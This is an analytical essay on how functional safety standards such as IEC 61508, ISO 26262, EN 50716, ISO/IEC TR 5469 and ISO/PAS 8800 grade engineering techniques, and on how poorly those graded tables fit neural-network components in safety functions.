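# Graded technique recommendations for machine-learning components in safety standards

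## How graded technique tables work and why learned components strain them

Engineers follow functional safety standards when the safety of a machine or plant depends on electronics and software. Several of these standards contain graded technique tables. The rows list engineering practices, such as boundary value testing or the use of a strongly typed programming language. The columns show how strongly each practice is recommended, depending on how much risk the software must control. The best-known tables are in Part 3 of IEC 61508, the general standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 3's abstract, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *IEC 61508-3:2010*, describes techniques and measures "graded against the required systematic capability", where systematic capability roughly means confidence that the design contains no dangerous mistakes. Railways, process plants,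 machinery and cars have their own related standards, some with similar tables.

The IEC 61508 tables deal with software that people write by hand, apart from an entry that advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults. Engineers now want to use components whose behaviour comes from data, such as a neural network that recognises people in camera images. Standards bodies therefore have to decide which practices to recommend for data collection, training and testing, and whether to grade the recommendations. Much of the evidence available to them is how well the older tables have worked.

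### Safety functions and integrity levels

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines functional safety as the safety that active electrical, electronic and programmable systems achieve by responding to hazardous situations. The definition covers a controller that closes a valve when the pressure climbs, but not a passive barrier such as a dike around a chemical tank. Closing the valve is a safety function, which means that it brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Stopping a robot arm when a person comes near is another safety function.

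Engineers assess the risk, compare it with what the company or the authorities accept, and assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) that reflects the gap. Each of the four levels corresponds to a band of permitted failure. For functions that have to act less than once a year on average, the band limits the probability of failure on demand. For functions that act more often or all the time, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

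| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free test hours to reach the band, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

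A function with a failure probability of 0.005, for example, is in the SIL 2 band. It may fail once in 200 demands, so it makes the accident it guards against 200 times rarer.

This works fairly well for hardware. Relays wear out and memory chips lose bits, and engineers can use field records to estimate the rate of such random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, but if a programmer typed the wrong comparison sign, every copy fails whenever the triggering conditions arise, so running a second identical copy alongside offers no protection. This is a systematic failure, which follows deterministically from a cause and which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can remove. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes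 how the field's focus moved from random to systematic failure as software took over safety functions.

In the 1980s, Lundteigen writes, many professionals doubted that programmable controllers belonged in safety systems. They found software less transparent than hardwired relays and harder to verify, they worried about faults that could stay hidden for years, and they had no accepted best practice for developing software. Industry responded to these concerns about ordinary software with the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. Engineers today make much the same complaints about neural networks.

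The last column of the table shows why measuring the software's failure rate directly is difficult. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need that chance to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, applied this calculation to software and got 34 years of faultless testing for a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 1, and 342 years for 10⁻⁶. The same formula gives the figures for SIL 3 and SIL 4. Running a thousand test rigs in parallel would reduce the time for SIL 4 to 34 years, but each correction to the code produces new software, so testing has to start again.

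For functions that act rarely, the same arithmetic, counted in demands, requires about 300 failure-free trials for SIL 2 and 30,000 for SIL 4. A laboratory could run that many, but the trials must resemble the demands the plant will make, and nobody knows those in advance with much precision.

IEC 61508 therefore sets requirements on how people develop software. Lundteigen explains that failure probabilities give engineers little guidance on how to write software, whereas engineers can use a SIL to sort practices by the effort they take. *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, a question-and-answer text hosted by the automation company Omron, adds that engineers generally have to assess protection against systematic failure qualitatively. The tables are the core of that qualitative approach.

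### Reading a table

The software tables use four grades: HR (highly recommended), R (recommended), a dash (no recommendation for or against), and NR (positively not recommended). Unlike the hardware tables in Part 2, the software tables have no "mandatory" grade, so no single software technique is compulsory, even at SIL 4.

The following entries come from the table on dynamic analysis and testing, as the testing-tool vendor Parasoft reproduces them. They concern structural coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs.

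| Entry | Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7a | 100% coverage of entry points | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| 7b | 100% coverage of statements | R | HR | HR | HR |
| 7c | 100% coverage of branches | R | R | HR | HR |
| 7d | 100% coverage of conditions (MC/DC) | R | R | R | HR |

For a function that stops a robot arm when a person is near and the arm is moving, any test that calls the function covers its entry point. A test in which both conditions hold covers every statement. Branch coverage needs another test in which the function does not stop the arm. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the person near, and one with only the arm moving. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) explains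 that testers use such criteria because they cannot try every input. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 has a similar progression, from statement coverage at the lowest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL A, to MC/DC at the highest, ASIL D.

In IEC 61508, a letter after the number marks alternative or equivalent techniques, of which the developer needs to satisfy only one. This rule needs to be applied sensibly to the coverage entries, because tests that achieve MC/DC also cover the branches, statements and entry points, but the reverse does not hold. On a literal reading, a SIL 4 developer could choose 7a, which is HR like the rest, and stop after calling every function once. To guard against this, developers must justify their choice, which they can do using the properties listed in Annex C of Part 3, such as predictability of behaviour.

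ISO 26262 also has lettered entries, with ++, + and o in place of HR, R and the dash, but more than one of them can be required. In a table on error handling reproduced in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), graceful degradation (1b) is the only mechanism with ++ at ASIL C. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy (1c) also has ++, and the paper interprets this as requiring both.

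Developers may also depart from the grades. According to the text that Omron hosts, anyone who leaves out an HR technique or uses an NR one should set out the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. Developers may replace an R technique with something of similar capability without justifying the change. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors from the British industry group The 61508 Association, allows alternative techniques that "meet the spirit" of the standard and makes the assessor responsible for checking that they suit the SIL. The assessor's independence is also graded. An independent person is HR at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 an independent person or department is NR, and only an independent organisation is acceptable.

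Annex C, as quoted in the guide, adds an informal scale for how rigorously a team should apply a technique. R1 means no objective acceptance criteria, or limited ones, such as black-box tests that rest on the tester's judgement. R2 means objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as coverage metrics. R3 means systematic reasoning that the software has the required property, such as a formal proof. (These labels are unrelated to the grade R.) The scale suggests R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, so a team at those levels can apply a technique acceptably with hardly any objective test of whether it worked. It suggests R2 "where available" for SIL 3 and the highest rigour available for SIL 4.

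### How a learned component comes about

A learned component is a software component whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. Suppose the robot's safety function relies on a camera and a neural network that detects people. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) describe the life cycle of such a component in their industry seminar slides, *AI and Functional safety*. It runs from data preparation through training and testing to deployment and monitoring, with retraining when performance drops.

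The developers first collect images and have people mark where a person appears in each. The images should sample the whole input space, meaning all the inputs and operating conditions the detector has to handle, such as night shifts, dark overalls, or someone kneeling behind a pallet. The developers then split the images into three sets. They train the network on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and hold back the test set until the end.

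The network is a function f_θ(x) that turns an image x into an output using a long list of numbers θ, the parameters. Training starts with more or less random values. For each batch of images, the training program computes a loss L, which grows as the outputs get further from the labels, and then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces L: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. After many thousands of these steps, the developers freeze the parameters and install the network in the robot. Running the network on new images is called inference, and consists of repeatedly multiplying, adding and applying simple fixed functions.

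Developers can apply engineering measures at each stage. They can check data labels, look for gaps in the input space, and make sure no test image is a near-duplicate of a training image. During training, they can record settings so that others can repeat the run, or add distorted images to make the network more robust. Verification measures include tests on held-back data, separate scores for difficult conditions, and simulation. In operation, a monitor can check for inputs unlike those in training, and a simpler supervisor can override the network or switch to a backup. Myklebust and colleagues note that existing functional safety standards do not cover these extra phases, although some methods from Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508 may still be relevant.

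Learned components also fail differently. A detector can miss a person in a cloud of steam without any broken hardware or bug in its code. This is a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in what the component can do rather than a fault inside it. It resembles a systematic failure in that every copy shares it, but there is no faulty line of code to find. The cause may be that the training data lacked photographs of such scenes. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), says more generally that the algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data and the assumptions behind the statistical methods.

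### What the tables take for granted

The software tables follow a top-down process. A team writes safety requirements, breaks them down into an architecture and then into modules, codes the modules, and tests each level against the description above it. Lundteigen's example starts from the requirement that the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure. The next level describes pressure readings through an input module, shutdown logic in a particular controller and a command to a valve. A lower level gives the rack, card and channel numbers. At every level, a reviewer can ask whether the parts together satisfy the description above them.

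"Detect a person" does not break down like that, because nobody can describe what a person looks like in terms of pixels. Labelled images have to take the place of that description. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists the absence of a prior specification first among its verification problems, followed by the difficulty of separating one behaviour of the system from another. For example, retraining the detector to see kneeling people may change how it handles standing ones.

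In 2010 Ladkin proposed that Part 3 should require an unambiguous functional specification that people could check for consistency and completeness, so plenty of hand-written safety software evidently lacked one. Its developers could have written one, though, which is much harder to say of the developers of a person detector.

The tables are also designed for programs whose behaviour reviewers and analysis tools can work out from the code. To make this easier, they recommend strong typing and restricted language subsets, and discourage pointers, recursion and unconditional jumps. A neural network's inference code can comply with all of this guidance. But an analyst who proves that the code never reads beyond the end of an array still doesn't know whether the network detects people in steam, because that depends on its parameters.

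Code coverage is the most visible problem. In hand-written code, a branch usually exists because a programmer had a particular case in mind, so an untested branch points to an untested case. A typical image network performs the same sequence of operations on every picture. One photograph of an empty floor can therefore execute nearly all of its statements, and the team could report close to 100% statement coverage before testing any image with a person in it. Even MC/DC adds little, because the code contains few decisions to test.

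Unlike most hand-written safety software, a learned component offers an error rate measured on held-back data. By the arithmetic above, about 30,000 test images of people without a miss would support a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000. But the images must be independent of one another, which successive video frames are not, and must match the conditions of use. Myklebust and colleagues list ways that match breaks down after deployment, including a new camera with a different resolution, gaps in a data stream, and deliberate attack.

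Lundteigen reaches a similar diagnosis from Annex C, identifying four properties that are difficult to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. The tables were meant to help secure all four. The IET guidance concludes that there is a gap between AI development and conventional good practice, and that developers will have to fill it with other kinds of safety argument.

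### Six lessons from the tables

Engineers have used these tables, and complained about them, since 1998. Their experience provides six lessons for judging any list of measures for learned components.

1. An assessor must be able to tell whether a team did an item, and did it well. The 61508 Association has assessors check that a validation plan carries a revision number, which takes a glance, and that the validation strategy is "adequate", which takes expertise and some agreed criterion. Vague labels make both harder: "formal methods", the table entry for mathematical specification and proof, covers hundreds of methods by Ladkin's reckoning.

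2. Grades record committee judgement more than measured effect. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) reports that major European companies repeatedly frustrated attempts to make formal methods mandatory for SIL 4 software. Measurement could hardly have settled the dispute, since *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) found strong evidence of their effectiveness in practice "still scarce".

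3. Stricter grades at higher SILs have no demonstrated link to failure rates. Ladkin knew of no reliable metrics for software at SIL 1 or above that depended on the methods alone; firms that could document excellent code also had a particular culture and a stable staff. The techniques may well work, but nobody had isolated their contribution.

4. The rule for alternatives matters as much as the list. In a Part 2 table that Lundteigen adapts, developers must select at least one measure from a group in which checklists and formal methods carry the same grade, even at SIL 4. If the rule said "all", the same rows would demand a different project.

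5. Lists age between editions. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia dates the second edition of Part 3 to April 2010 and lists the third only as a project, while the IEC issued a supplement on mathematical and logical techniques, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), in between. A lecture, the University of Edinburgh's *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024), judges many of the techniques in the companion catalogue, Part 7, out of date, though it also misdates the last revision to 2002.

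6. Performing the listed techniques can displace the argument that the system is safe. The text that Omron hosts warns that the tables "are not checklists" and that no algorithm for combining techniques guarantees success, yet Ladkin objected that Part 3 required no demonstration of the software's properties at all. For AI, Myklebust and colleagues recommend an explicit assurance argument, a case that the particular system is acceptably safe, made much as one would make it in court.

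## Two standards whose tables advise against machine learning

The simplest way to deal with machine learning in a graded technique table is to grade the whole technology in a single row. The European railway standard EN 50716 has had such a row since 2023. IEC 61508 has an older row on artificial intelligence that many readers treat the same way, although it was meant to cover something else.

### The fault correction row in IEC 61508

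Table A.2 of Part 3 lists techniques for software architecture, including ways for a program to handle faults while it runs. Row 5, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", has a dash at SIL 1 and NR at SILs 2, 3 and 4. The IEC (1997) used the same grades in a draft of the first edition. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives these grades for the current edition, published in 2010.

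In Part 7, the catalogue of techniques, the IEC (2000) describes the row's technique as a system that follows trends to forecast faults, then corrects them or takes supervisory action during operation. The system's rules might come directly from the specifications, and engineers could check the rules against them. Nothing in the description involves learning from data. Its two references are a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by people.

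The catalogue entry gives no direct reason for the negative grades, but it refers to a warning about error-correcting codes, which says that a safety-related system should normally discard faulty data because it can correct only some errors properly. The next row in Table A.2, dynamic reconfiguration, covers systems that move their functions onto the remaining hardware after a failure. It has the same grades as row 5, and no other row in the 1997 draft's technique tables has an NR. The committee was probably worried that both techniques let a system rearrange itself in operation, possibly in ways that nobody had tested. It doesn't seem to have objected to AI as such. From SIL 2 upwards, the same table recommends a "safety bag", an independent monitor that stops the main computer from doing anything unsafe, and the only reference for it in Part 7 is the paper "Using AI Techniques to Improve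 Software Safety".

On a literal reading, then, row 5 does not apply to a neural network that detects people near a robot, because the network corrects no faults. Many readers have taken the row more broadly. The Analog Devices post treats it as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1. The post also reports finding no mention of AI in ISO 26262 and concludes that, in theory, the same advice would apply to cars. Milburn and Erskine (2019), in a paper on railway safety, applied the row to AI that drives trains, controls traffic or schedules maintenance. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, found "no usable information" on AI in IEC 61508.

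ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not settle the matter, although its Annex A comments on how each technique in the Part 3 tables applies to AI. For row 5, the edition from the Bureau of Indian Standards has only a note that the requirement is under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3. The entry for dynamic reconfiguration has the same note and gives the example of a robot that keeps adjusting its network's weights as it learns. That robot is much closer to the original worry than a network whose parameters the developers froze before installation.

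### What Edition 3 does with the row

The third edition of IEC 61508 had not appeared by early December 2026. The IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June, and voting closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The foreword of the draft that the IEC circulated in February 2025 limits all requirements on AI to references in the scope clause, which direct readers to guidance outside the standard. Taken literally, this removes row 5. The committee also decided to keep the old row numbers and write "Not Used" against deleted techniques, so that companies would not have to rework their compliance tools. But the foreword does not mention row 5, and the list of changes that the IEC has since issued for the final version does not mention AI. Readers will need the published Table A.2 to confirm whether row 5 has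 been removed.

The draft of Edition 3's Part 4, which contains the definitions, adds "software technology classes" for sorting AI. These correspond to the AI technology classes in TR 5469. Existing safety standards suffice for class I, class II needs additional requirements, and no known additions would be enough for class III. BSI, the British standards body, published for comment a draft scope clause that applies IEC 61508 to class I, and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned series on AI and functional safety.

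The scope clause in the IEC's draft of Part 3 is less clear. It appears to include classes II and III unconditionally. That makes little sense for a class that existing standards cannot cover, so it may be a drafting error. Either way, developers will have to look in TS 22440 for the actual measures. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a blog post by a functional safety engineer, predicts that the new edition will make "some provision" for non-deterministic algorithms without going into detail. The post adds that nobody has settled how much statistical testing such algorithms need.

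### The railway row

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), usually cited as EN 50716, is the European standard for developing railway software. It replaced EN 50128 in November 2023. Row 13 of its architecture table, Table A.3, is "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The row is not limited to fault correction, so it covers a neural network used for any purpose on the train.

| Row | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
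|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3, Table A.2, row 5: AI fault correction | (no such level) | --- | NR | NR | NR |
| EN 50716, Table A.3, row 13: AI and machine learning | --- | NR | NR | NR | NR |

Basic Integrity is the railway level below SIL 1, for software with little or no effect on safety. *AI in railway software*, a white paper from the software company Critical Software, describes Table A.3 as prohibiting AI as an architecture element at any SIL. The NR grades in the lower row follow from that description.

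But "prohibits" is probably too strong. Under the IEC 61508 convention, developers can still justify using an NR technique. Annex C.3 of EN 50716 also discusses what a developer would have to do to implement a SIL function with machine learning, which would be pointless if the standard ruled it out. A revised version of the annex appears in a draft amendment of April 2026, most of which is available in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. It treats the model and the training algorithm as conventional software, to which the standard's normal requirements apply. The platform that runs the trained network needs its own software, probably developed to the same requirements. Developers would have to supplement the usual techniques only for the training process and the trained network.

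The annex then lists four challenges that explain the negative grades. The committee calls them hard, meaning that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those under development. A camera system that looks for obstacles on the track can illustrate all four.

1. **Training data.** The data must be accurate, and must include enough cases that the train is sufficiently unlikely to meet a situation missing from them, such as a fallen tree under snow.
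2. **Verifying the trained software.** The committee considers the structure of a trained network impossible to see or analyse. Engineers therefore don't know how much their tests cover, and cannot fill the gaps with static analysis, which examines a program without running it.
3. **Validating the function.** Developers use machine learning because it generalises to cases that nobody defined in advance, which leaves them without a full specification to check the obstacle detector against.
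4. **Adversarial inputs and missing causality.** Small changes to an image can alter the output. A network may also rely on something that merely accompanies obstacles, such as the background of the depot where the team staged its photographs.

These difficulties are real, but some are matters of degree. According to the comments in TR 5469, for instance, some of an AI system can be formally verified, though hardly the whole. The committee could also have defined "sufficiently unlikely" with a number, such as fewer than one situation in 1,000 missing from the training data. By the arithmetic for failure-free testing, a team could support that figure with about 3,000 situations sampled independently from normal service, none of them new. A higher SIL could require 30,000. The team would still need a rule for deciding when a situation counts as new, and this may be the harder part. Even so,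 such a requirement would distinguish SIL 1 from SIL 4, which row 13 does not.

### The draft amendment of April 2026

CENELEC's railway committee drew up the amendment, prA1, to correct misunderstandings about the AI provisions. The main one was about support tools, the programs engineers use during development, such as compilers and test generators. Some readers had applied row 13 of Table A.3 to these tools, but the table covers the software that runs on the train or in the signalling system.

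The draft therefore states that Table A.3 is for the architecture of run-time functions and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code or application data. A team could thus use a language model to draft code for a SIL 4 signalling function without row 13 applying, though the code would still have to meet the standard's other SIL 4 requirements. This distinction makes sense because reviewers can read generated code, unlike a network's parameters, and analyse it with ordinary tools.

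According to a new note, AI can form part of a tool in any of the standard's three classes, T1 to T3. These range from tools that cannot affect the executable code, such as text editors, to tools whose output ends up in it, such as compilers. The model behind a cloud service may change from one month to the next, so under the draft developers should also consider how they will reproduce results years later, for example by keeping local copies, and should record the versions of models, data sets and external services. They may need the vendor's help to do so.

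For Basic Integrity, the dash in row 13 already leaves developers free to use machine learning. The committee planned for the amendment to acknowledge this possibility explicitly and give examples of non-safety-critical applications. It did not plan to change the dash into a recommendation. The only edit to row 13 is a more precise cross-reference to the parts of the annex on run-time software.

The committee limited itself to broadly editorial changes for two reasons. It found less restrictive provisions difficult to justify because the railway sector has no mature and widely accepted standards for verifying and validating AI. It also argued that clarification without new requirements would leave developers room to explore AI where this is safe. The second argument applies to tools and Basic Integrity, but hardly to the use of a learned component at SIL 1.

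The lack of accepted standards is a more serious reason, but it makes any change to the grades depend on other committees. Meanwhile, the subject is moving from IEC 61508 to TS 22440. If every sector waits for a general standard, there will be few approved projects on which to base one.

CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to respond to the draft. CENELEC does not appear to have made the outcome public. The catalogue entry at iTeh Standards, written before the enquiry closed, forecasts publication on 25 April 2027.

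### Is one row enough?

An assessor can check a row like this in minutes, without expertise in machine learning, by looking in the architecture for any run-time component that learned its behaviour from data. Anyone who wants an exception has to justify it.

An NR grade also spares the committee from grading techniques on weak evidence. If a table marked a robust training method as HR at SIL 3, teams would apply it and believe they could claim SIL 3, whether or not it reduced dangerous failures enough. If the four challenges are as hard as the committee believes, NR is the more accurate grade.

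The label "artificial intelligence" is imprecise, though, because it covers far more than neural networks. The introduction to TR 5469 counts applied statistics and estimation theory among AI technologies. By that definition, row 13 could apply to a conventional filter that estimates a train's speed from noisy sensors. People also leave the label off systems that qualify. The Analog Devices post notes that they call a system that reads handwriting "optical character recognition", not AI. A developer could therefore avoid the row by choosing a different name. "Machine learning" is a better label, but it still puts a decision tree with ten fitted thresholds, which a reviewer can check by hand, in the same row as an image network.

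More seriously, the row grades the technology without regard to its use. Milburn and Erskine's examples range from driving a train, where an error can kill within seconds, to scheduling maintenance, where staff may have weeks to notice one. The required SIL reflects some of this difference, but row 13's recommendation is the same at every SIL. The row also does not distinguish between a network that decides alone whether to brake and one that can only add braking to what a conventional system commands. If a developer persuades the assessor to accept a learned component, the row does not specify which measures to apply.

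The confusion over tools arose for the same reason. The row named a technology, and readers applied it wherever that technology was used. If the amendment appears on schedule, the correction will have taken almost three and a half years, so the row caused more trouble than it seemed likely to.

A committee could keep most of the convenience by adding the component's role to the label. One row could grade learned components that can cause an accident on their own, and another could grade components whose dangerous outputs a conventional monitor can block. An assessor could still start from the architecture diagram. The split would help only where such a monitor is feasible. A simple program can reject a command to exceed the speed limit, but to tell when the camera had missed a fallen tree, it would have to detect obstacles itself, which is the task the train needs the neural network for.

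## Re-reading the existing tables row by row for neural networks

The railway committee added one row to cover machine learning. Committees can also keep their existing rows and ask whether a team could apply each technique to a neural network. Researchers did this for ISO 26262 in 2017 and 2018, and the ISO/IEC committee that wrote TR 5469 later did it for IEC 61508. The approach is attractive because assessors already know the rows and companies have procedures for them. Its main weakness is that many of the rows concern program code, which has little influence on what a trained network does.

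### Two analyses of ISO 26262

Part 6 of ISO 26262 contains the software tables for road vehicles. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 techniques in the 2011 first edition of Part 6. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside individual software units, the smallest parts of a program that a team designs and tests separately, and would connect the units with ordinary code. This left 34 unit-level techniques to assess.

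Some techniques in the existing tables apply directly to neural networks. Most of these treat the unit as a black box. In error guessing, for example, testers try inputs that they expect to cause trouble. Fault injection also applies directly, although it involves changing the unit's internals, because engineers can cut connections or change weights at random. Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, colleagues go through a design step by step, which they cannot do with a list of weights. The rest make no sense for a network. For example, ISO 26262 discourages using one variable name for several purposes, but a trained network has no variable names.

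About 40% of the 34 techniques (roughly 14) did not apply to neural networks at all, and the share was similar among those graded recommended or highly recommended. Ten of the 34 are rules for source code, such as limiting pointers and avoiding recursion, and these probably account for most of the techniques that did not apply. Many of the techniques that applied directly had the highest grade, ++, but mostly at the lower ASILs, so the old tables are least useful at the higher ASILs, where the risk is greatest.

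Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard should specify the intent and required maturity of each technique, but not its details. For example, it could require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques instead of setting a rule on variable names. This would also remove a bias towards languages like C that makes other mature programming styles hard to use. However, a script can check variable names, while a person would have to judge what counts as clear and who has to accept it. Few techniques for neural networks were widely accepted at the time, and a year later Salay and Czarnecki wrote in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that most good practice in machine learning still lacked consensus and documentation.

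That longer analysis covers every requirement in Part 6. The number of methods rises from 75 to 83, probably because it includes eight topics for coding guidelines. Salay and Czarnecki identified two obstacles: developers cannot completely specify what the component should do, and people cannot interpret the trained network. To estimate the damage, they calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing would remain at each ASIL:

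S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

The sums run over all methods m of one type. C(m) is 1 if the method still works under the given conditions and 0 if it doesn't. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at ASIL a and 2 if it highly recommends it. A score of 1 means every recommended method still works. The averages over the four ASILs were as follows.

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
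|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of both verification and testing is lost. Without interpretability, hardly any testing is lost, but three quarters of verification is, because it includes reviews, static analysis and proofs. A camera-based person detector has both problems, a combination that the paper does not score. At most 26% of the verification and 52% of the testing would remain, because the remaining share cannot exceed the lower figure in each column. If every method that remains usable under each problem alone also remains usable under both, at least 49% of the testing remains, but possibly none of the verification.

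These figures measure how many of the listed methods a team could still carry out, not how much safety the methods deliver. The weights come from the grades, but a highly recommended method is not known to be twice as effective as a recommended one. Still, the scores vary so little between ASILs that the weighting probably has little effect on the overall pattern.

### What Salay and Czarnecki added

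To fill the gaps, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* amends three existing requirements and adds twelve. One new requirement is that developers show they need machine learning. A team can completely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with radar or laser sensors, but it cannot do the same for "detect pedestrians within 10 metres". If the car only has to avoid hitting things, the obstacle requirement is enough. By this test, some robot cells would not need a neural network either, since a laser scanner can stop the arm whenever anything comes near.

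Where developers do need a network, they should write the strongest partial specification they can. It could include a necessary condition, such as a pedestrian being less than 8 feet tall, and invariants, which are changes to the input that must not change the output. If F is the detector and g moves the contents of an image one pixel to the right, then F(g(x)) = F(x) should hold for every image x. Unlike a set of labelled photographs, such a rule covers images that nobody has collected. Developers also need a separate data specification that requires the images to represent the input space, with more examples of the riskier situations.

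Other requirements deal with the features a network relies on and the reasons for its test results. The average brightness of an image is not an acceptable sign of a pedestrian, however well the two correlate in the training data. The team should find out why tests pass as well as why they fail, because a network that recognises people by the yellow line painted where they usually stand would pass many tests for the wrong reason.

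An assessor could check some of these requirements fairly easily, such as the justification for using machine learning. Confirming that a partial specification is the strongest possible, or that no more interpretable type of model would have worked, would be much harder. None of the twelve requirements has a grade for each ASIL, so the proposal replaces part of a graded list with an ungraded one.

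Salay and Czarnecki also left one testing requirement unchanged and concluded from it that a team must treat every failed test as serious at every ASIL, because programmers can correct any software error they know about. A network that handles 99% of 10,000 test images correctly leaves 100 failures to investigate. Retraining may correct some of them and introduce new ones.

Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020) later worked in the opposite direction in *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*. They searched the machine-learning literature for techniques that could help meet ISO 26262's requirements and sorted them by development phase. Researchers had published many individual techniques, but there was little guidance on using them to support a standard.

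### The gap analysis in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), now includes its own analysis of this kind in Annex C, "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML". The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements, and it runs from page 130 to page 136. ISO sells the full text, and the free preview shows nothing else of the annex. Salay and Czarnecki needed about 25 pages for Part 6 alone, so seven pages probably leave room for a summary of the gaps but not for much discussion of individual methods.

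Annex F covers how to identify software units within systems based on neural networks. The unit-level techniques in ISO 26262 assume that developers already know what a unit is. Salay and colleagues avoided most of the problem by treating each network as one unit and advising against networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network may develop parts with distinct functions, but retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily, so a team would have no stable units to test.

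ISO/PAS 8800 relies on the older ISO 26262 for much of the safety work. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a traffic-sign detector, where developers must still use ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that assessors also use ISO 26262 for a pre-processing component without AI, even if it is part of an AI system. The existing tables therefore still apply to a program that resizes camera images, and the gap concerns the network that receives those images.

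### Classes and usage levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 makes a similar division for functional safety in general. Its AI technology classes apply to the elements of a system and run from class I (existing standards suffice) to class III (no known additions would be enough). In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the C++ libraries that execute a neural network are an example of class I, while the deep learning model itself more likely belongs in class II or III.

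Whether existing standards apply to the model depends largely on where its parameters come from and whether anyone can check them. Suppose a robot limits its speed to a + b·d, where d is the distance to the nearest person. If engineers choose a and b, existing standards apply. The standards may also apply if a program fits the two numbers to data, because an engineer can check the result against what is known about stopping distances. Nobody can check the millions of parameters in an image network this way.

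A second scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function. The examples below are for the robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions | A network stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make automated decisions | A network checks the camera for signs of wear |
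| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool generates the logic for stopping the arm |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A tool helps to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner changes how often the arm has to stop for people |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network counts parcels on a separate computer |

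For class I, existing standards suffice at every usage level. For class II, teams need additional requirements at levels A1 to C, which they derive from the component's desired properties. For class III, the committee knew of no adequate set of requirements at these levels. At level D, existing standards suffice for every class because the isolation protects the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which TR 5469 allows the AI to keep learning during operation.

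Unlike the railway row, the usage levels distinguish a network that makes safety decisions from one that engineers use as a tool, which is the distinction CENELEC had to clarify in its draft amendment. But for class II, the classification table has the same entry, "Appropriate set of requirements", at every level from A1 to C. It does not indicate whether A1 needs stronger evidence than A2, and the classification does not use the SIL. A developer who has settled on "class II, usage level A1" must still work out which requirements are appropriate.

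### What Annex A adds to the old tables

Annex A of TR 5469 contains 19 tables, one for each technique table in Part 3 of IEC 61508. The rows are the same, but each has a comment on how the technique applies to AI instead of SIL grades. The annex has 152 rows in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. In 79 of them, the entire comment is that the technique also applies to AI elements. About 40 other comments distinguish between elements of the system. Only one, on stateless software design, is a plain no.

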